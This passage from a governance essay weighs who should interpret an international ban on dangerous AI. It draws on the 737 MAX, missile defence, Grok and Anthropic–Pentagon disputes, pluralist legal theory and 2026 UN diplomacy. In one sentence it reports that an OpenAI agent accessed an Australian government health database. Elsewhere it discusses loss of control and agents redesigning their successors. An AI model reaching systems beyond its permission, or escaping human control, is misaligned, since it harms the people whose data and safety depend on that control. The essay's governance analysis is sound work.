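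The judges in the two lawsuits decided what the government may do to a company that insists on its own limits. They have not decided what counts as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, so their rulings provide little evidence of how a court would interpret a red line. The dispute is also an imperfect example of interpretive pluralism, because the two sides disagreed about whether the limits should exist at all.

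The dispute does show how little one company's refusal achieves when other suppliers are available. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own deal. OpenAI said it had agreed on safeguards with the Pentagon, which Amodei privately dismissed as "safety theater". Competition between suppliers amounts to an any-permit rule, where a use can go ahead if any one supplier allows it, so the strictest company can refuse to take part but may not prevent the use.

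Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI team leader, and Jessica Dorsey, a law professor, think both sides were arguing about the wrong line. In *Testing the Limits*, they describe company red lines on fully autonomous weapons as a very low bar. They worry more about AI that helps people choose targets, which these limits allow. American forces used such tools to help strike more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of their war with Iran. At that speed, people may approve each strike without having time to check it. A narrow ban can fail to address this more common danger even when it is read strictly.

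### Which reading won, and who acted fastest

| Dispute | Which reading won | Whether one stop bound others | Who moved fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The strict one, after a second crash | Not legally, but closed airspace limited where the plane could fly | China's regulator, in about a day |
| Missile defence | The strict one, until the US left the treaty | Yes, inside the US, because Congress withheld money | The administration, which loosened the rule |
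| Nuclear tests | The strict one in public, with secret breaches alleged | No | Governments with test sites |
| Grok | The strict one, slowly and unevenly | No | Indonesia and Malaysia |
| Anthropic | Still undecided | No, because other suppliers were available | The president and the Defense Department |

The strict reading did best when its opponents needed something from its supporters. American airlines needed foreign airspace, and the Reagan administration needed money from Congress. Anthropic had no comparable leverage over the Pentagon, which could buy AI elsewhere. This suggests that, for an AI ban, it matters who controls the things a developer cannot easily replace, such as advanced chips, electricity or access to a large market. A country that makes essential chip-making equipment might be able to stop a training run even if it had no formal authority over the treaty, while a regulator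 in a small country could declare the same run illegal and not slow it.

This result challenges constitutionalists because practical control was enough in the first two disputes, without the right to a final ruling. It also challenges pluralists, because having many interpreters did not ensure that the cautious ones had any control. Relying on practical control also gives the strong a large advantage, since they can use the same leverage to enforce a loose reading. Vergnolle reports that the US government has pressed Europe to enforce its digital rules less strictly.

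Executive bodies acted much faster than courts and legislatures. China grounded the MAX within about a day of the crash, and Indonesia blocked Grok about a week after the first official warnings. Congress took about two years to cut off funding for the disputed missile tests, and the European Commission had still not ruled on Grok after ten months. A ban on fast-moving AI therefore needs an official who can order a stop, which slower bodies can review later.

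But quick action could weaken a safety limit as well as protect it. The official who acted fastest in the Anthropic dispute was punishing a company for keeping a limit, and the Reagan administration announced its looser reading before anyone in the Senate could object. None of these five disputes had an interim rule like the one considered earlier, which lets officials stop a project quickly but not approve one quickly, so we can't tell from them how well such a rule would work.

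Independent authorities also helped mainly once they had evidence of their own. Regulators relied on Boeing's analysis and X's risk reports until two new planes had crashed and anyone could see the images on X. If an AI agent redesigns its successor, the decisive evidence may stay inside the company.

### The failures missing from the record

People were still around to study all five disputes afterwards. If a ban on an irreversible danger had failed completely, there might be nobody to write the case study, and if it had failed badly but not completely, the history of safety rules would look very different. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe than it seems. For a disaster that would have killed everyone, it is almost no evidence, because anyone alive to check would see a clean record however large the risk had been.

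Five cases would be far too few even without this problem. Suppose 45 per cent of such disputes ended in catastrophe. Five chosen at random would still all avoid it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). These five were also not chosen at random. They are well known because authorities argued in public, and in at least three, a single wrong decision could not have caused a global catastrophe.

Public disputes are also a poor guide to errors that all regulators share, because when they all misread a rule in the same way, there is no disagreement to record. Regulators shared such an error in the months between the two MAX crashes, and people examined that period closely only because the second plane crashed. If the fault had been rarer, textbooks might now cite the MAX as an example of efficient cooperation between regulators.

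Some breaches stay hidden for years. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the truth only in 1992. Because the programme was secret, a historian writing in 1978 could reasonably have counted the treaty as a success.

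Wrongful bans are also missing from the record, because nobody can easily count the medicines or safer machines that a mistaken refusal prevented. So we can't tell from the record how often either kind of error happens. It is better evidence of how disputes unfold, such as how long Congress took or why regulators trusted the FAA. Even there, the lessons come from cases where there was a warning first, such as the AI testing incidents of 2026 and the MAX, which crashed twice before most of the world stopped flying it.

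## Which arrangement states and publics could accept as legitimate

Who has the right to interpret an AI ban is a separate question from whose interpretation people would obey. A country that controls chips may be able to stop a training run abroad, but that does not give it the right to decide what the ban means. A foreign developer can ignore a court's ruling even when the court has the right to interpret a treaty its country has signed. The answers to the two questions affect each other, because governments tend to resist a body that they think has no right to rule on them.

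### Communities and the outsiders they put at risk

Whoever decides what a vague word such as "explicit" means in effect finishes the rule, and if a foreign body decides, it may bind people to something their government never accepted. This is the main reason to let each political community interpret the rules it lives under. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the related complaint that small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. She was speaking on 23 November 2026, when her government and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

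Local interpreters may also notice things that others miss. AI models can be less safe in Caribbean creoles and many African languages than in English, so an evaluator in Bridgetown might find a breach that one in California overlooked.

People outside a community have a claim too. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australians had no vote on how an American company should contain its models. In Bridgetown, Mottley said yes when an interviewer asked whether an AI lab should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the lab's models in an emergency.

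Mottley was defending both claims, which are usually compatible. A small state can want both a say in the rules that bind it and protection from decisions made elsewhere. The claims conflict when one community wants to interpret the ban more loosely than the people it endangers would accept.

The outsiders' claim needs some limit, because almost everything a large country does affects foreigners. A reasonable version would cover risks of irreversible harm that people cannot avoid by taking their own precautions. Outsiders could help decide how much of this risk to allow, and a developer that stayed within that limit would need no further permission from them. This would answer the objection that every large training run carries some tiny risk of this kind and nobody can ask eight billion people to approve each one. The claim therefore supports giving outsiders a part in setting the floor,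 but little say over stricter local rules.

Krisch's argument from public autonomy requires a community to show that it takes outsiders seriously. His discussion of genetically modified products suggests how he would apply this requirement. He thinks the World Trade Organization (WTO) benefits from including more countries than Europe does, but weakens its claim by ignoring a widely supported treaty on biosafety. When Europe insists on deciding for itself, it includes fewer of the people affected, but he thinks the roots of its position in public feeling and democratic practice partly make up for that.

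Public support at home could do little to justify a country letting AI agents redesign their successors without review. A farmer who loses European customers can look for others, but people who permanently lose control over AI have no similar remedy. Krisch's own requirement therefore limits pluralism here, but only weakly, because it entitles other states only to disregard the lax reading, which does not stop the project. Each state would also judge for itself whether another had met the requirement.

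Some pluralists have accepted a firmer limit. Krisch describes a group of English writers, including Harold Laski, who wanted voluntary associations to hold much of the power that states claimed. Most of them still wanted the state to enforce common norms and settle disputes between associations. The contemporary theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further and imagines society as an archipelago of associations, none of which can command another. Even he keeps the state as an "umpire" that maintains order and leaves questions of justice open. Preventing an uncontrollable AI system looks more like keeping order than like settling what is just. But these writers could rely on an existing state to act as umpire, and there is no world state to fill that role globally.

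Krisch's requirement also counts against leaving the ban to the United States and China. He thinks institutions that exclude many of the people they affect deserve no respect unless they have a compelling justification for the exclusion. One of his examples is the Basel Committee, which drafts financial rules for the rest of the world. A council of two would be even more exclusive. Its defenders could argue that an emergency leaves no time for wider consultation. That might justify letting the two powers order a stop, but it is hard to see how it would justify letting them loosen the ban for everyone.

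One remedy would be to reserve seats for states without frontier developers on the panel that can let a paused project resume. These states would gain less from the project but share its danger, so they would have less reason to excuse it. They could still be pressured, since many depend on the leading AI powers for trade, aid or access to models.

### Whether strong states prefer one body or many

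That pressure is central to the best-known argument against the idea that fragmentation helps weak states. In *The Empire's New Clothes*, Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue that powerful states deliberately preserve a system of many international bodies with narrow tasks and overlapping authority. Narrow bodies make it harder for weak states to trade support across subjects. If one body dealt with chips and another with AI incidents, Kenya could not easily offer its vote on chips in exchange for help with AI incidents. Overlapping authority makes the system hard to repair. Because the disorder looks accidental, powerful states escape responsibility for it.

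Benvenisti, in *International Law in the Age of Bilateralism*, explains the first of these effects with a game devised by the political economist Barry Weingast. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two citizens. The ruler moves first and may violate the rights of either. The ruler succeeds unless both citizens resist.

Suppose, for illustration, that a citizen loses 1 by resisting and 4 by being the victim of a violation. In a single round, the citizen whom the ruler has left alone avoids losing 1 by keeping quiet, so the victim gets no help. If the game continues and the ruler might choose either citizen next time, keeping quiet avoids a loss of 1 now but risks a loss of 4 later, and the two may decide to resist together. The ruler can prevent this by repeatedly exploiting one citizen and sharing the gains with the other, which Weingast considers the most likely outcome.

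Benvenisti compares the ruler to a powerful state, which can divide weaker states by making each negotiation look like a one-off and by giving them few opportunities to settle their differences. Creating many separate organisations helps it do both. Under an AI ban, a leading power could interpret the ban loosely and offer a few countries cheap access to its models if they did not object.

The game shows how fragmentation could serve powerful states, but not that they intended it. How they responded to coalitions of weaker states is better evidence of intent. Brazil and India led coalitions at the WTO that gave them more influence than their economies alone would have. *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (Rolland 2007) examines how states have used trade preferences and bilateral or regional agreements to counter such coalitions. Benvenisti adds that the Obama administration negotiated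 separately with the European Union and with eleven Pacific countries, and that China built its Belt and Road Initiative through bilateral deals with more than sixty partners. These choices fit the theory, although governments also make bilateral deals because they are quicker to conclude.

Krisch concludes nearly the opposite about power, since he expects a central settlement to entrench the strong. But his evidence, such as Hirschl's study of political elites, comes mostly from national constitutions, whereas a state can usually leave a treaty it dislikes.

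Benvenisti's later paper makes the two positions easier to reconcile. He argues that powerful states set up multilateral organisations after 1945 because they could control them, and turned to bilateral deals as that control weakened. On this account, strong states support whichever arrangement they can steer, whether it has one body or many. This is a problem for constitutionalists, because a great power might abandon a final interpreter that is independent enough to protect weak states. It is also a problem for pluralists, because a great power can deal with many interpreters one at a time.

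Negotiators often try to keep powerful states in an organisation by giving them a veto. Krisch would object because he would give no community a veto. Benvenisti and Downs would also object because they oppose an order that only the powerful can alter. A veto would at least address their complaint about responsibility, because everyone could see which government had blocked a ruling.

Whether states and publics could accept a veto depends largely on what it covers. A state that could block any finding against itself would in practice be exempt from the ban. But a veto that only blocked relaxations of the ban would protect outsiders as well as the state holding it, and many states could be given one with little harm. The Scher draft appears to give the United States and China both kinds of veto.

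The public may care less about vetoes than governments do. In a 2004 poll that Krisch cites, 68 per cent of Americans supported majority decisions in international economic organisations, while 29 per cent insisted on an American veto. In 2009 just over a quarter wanted the UN to have a leading role in which every country had to follow its policies. These polls are old and did not cover a technology that many people connect with national security. But they suggest that a government could not assume its voters would reject an outside ruling.

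A long list of signatories would not prove that a treaty was legitimate. *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2014) quotes the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compares most states' consent to a treaty with the consent people give when they upgrade a computer's operating system. If the two leading powers wrote an AI ban and offered it to everyone else as a take-it-or-leave-it deal, many governments would probably sign because they saw no alternative.

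### Wide membership and strict duties

The trade-off between breadth (wide membership) and depth (strict duties) also limits what states could accept. Cihon and colleagues report that in 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The 125 parties to the Uruguay Round needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut, though those talks also covered many other issues. Each additional government brings its own objections, and negotiators often resolve them by weakening the text.

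*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* looks for the same pattern in the effects of trade agreements. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries largely from the size of their economies and the distance between them, to estimate how much trade membership of the WTO or its predecessor added. Both institutions had their greatest effect on trade when they had the fewest members, and the effect shrank as more countries joined until it was statistically insignificant. This result is consistent with the trade-off but doesn't prove it, because the countries that joined later may also have differed from the founders in ways that reduced the effect.

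Weakening a treaty to attract a state may not secure that state's membership. Cihon and colleagues point out that negotiators made major concessions to bring the United States into the Paris climate agreement, but its participation proved temporary.

They suggest starting with a critical mass of willing states, or splitting a subject into several treaties so that reluctant powers can join some of them. Splitting might suit red lines fairly well, because a government could accept a ban on self-replicating systems while rejecting one on social scoring. But it would break up the cross-subject coalitions that Benvenisti and Downs want to protect.

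Which states join a safety-critical prohibition matters more than how many do. Fifty countries without a frontier developer could accept very strict duties without stopping any dangerous training runs. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, seems to have had this in mind on 7 September 2026, when he called on the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). That group might be small enough to accept strict duties, and its members control things developers need.

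It would also leave out most of the people at risk. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion on AI before. A treaty could address this by letting every party help choose the panel that reviews disputed projects, while host and supplier states accept the inspections. The host states might not agree to that.

### What governments had accepted by December 2026

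Guterres asked at the Bridgetown summit for a multilateral framework that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

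His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the plan more modestly before the summit. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Gill says that the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. According to Xinhua, the summit's closing statement urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

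Oversight under a framework like this could be independent but not binding. An international panel might publish its opinion that the research director's standing approval was not "explicit" authorisation, and each government could still disagree. Common tests would resolve some honest disputes about facts, but a government that wanted a lax reading could keep it.

The investment matters because a government that cannot examine an AI system can make little use of a right to interpret the ban. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A country without its own evaluators would have to rely on findings from the developer or a richer state.

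Smaller groups have moved a little faster. The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the title given in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*), which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders have signed France's Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron argued in a message to the summit that market access should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles.

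The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, have agreed on much less. They had a narrow deal on AI incidents by 23 September, when the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from advanced AI, including loss of control. At that meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

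Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

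None of these accounts mentions a shared definition of a forbidden system, joint inspections or a body to settle disputes. "Human control" is also vaguer than the Global Call's wording. A government could say an AI agent was under human control because a research director had once signed a document.

The current American position is hard to reconcile with a UN body whose interpretation would bind everyone. It is easier to reconcile with a bilateral arrangement, which could develop from the deal on incidents but would have the same problem with outsiders as the council in the Scher draft.

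### If the leading AI states refuse to join

Pluralists can make a practical argument that does not depend on the merits of pluralism. If the leading AI states did not join a central interpreter, it would bind mostly countries with little AI development to ban, so several imperfect interpreters that together covered every developer might do better.

Suppose companies propose ten dangerous projects, eight of them in countries that refuse to join the treaty, and each project that goes ahead has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A central interpreter would review only the two projects in treaty countries, with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly permitting each, and the other eight would go ahead. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁸ × 0.99², or about 58 per cent. If national regulators reviewed all ten, with a 40 per cent chance of wrongly permitting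 each, the chance would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 per cent. The risk is lower under national regulators, even though they make four times as many errors per review, because they review every project. A central interpreter that covered all ten would reduce it to about 10 per cent.

The result depends on why the leading states refuse. If they object only to a foreign body interpreting the ban, their own regulators could still enforce it. But if they object to the ban itself, nobody will review the eight projects in their territory, and the chance of a catastrophe with national regulators rises to about 60 per cent, slightly worse than with the central interpreter. Kratsios's objection to global governance is compatible with a strict American ban, but a government can also use that objection to avoid any ban.

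Cihon and colleagues offer some historical support for partial arrangements. Some scholars think the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate helped climate policy by bypassing a deadlock in UN talks. It secured non-binding commitments from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Such commitments can be useful for cutting emissions, since each tonne avoided does a little good. They are less reassuring for self-replicating AI, where one developer that ignores the commitment could endanger everyone.

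If other countries settle for separate interpretations whenever a great power refuses to join, great powers have a good reason to refuse. Benvenisti and Downs would probably see this as another way for strong states to get the fragmentation that suits them.

Willing states could instead agree on a minimum standard, choose one interpreter for it, and refuse market access or essential supplies to developers that fell short. Macron's condition for market access could work this way, as could Mottley's demand that buyers be able to switch off what they have bought. Neither requires a great power's consent, but both would do little about a model that a company trained in its own country and used only for its own research, unless the coalition also included suppliers of chips or chip-making equipment.

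Such a coalition would be enforcing its reading against countries that had no vote on it, which is Krisch's complaint about the Financial Action Task Force. The coalition would have a better defence than the task force, because it would be protecting its citizens from a risk that foreign developers impose on them. That defence would justify a narrow limit on uncontrollable AI, but not additional rules that mainly protected the coalition's companies.
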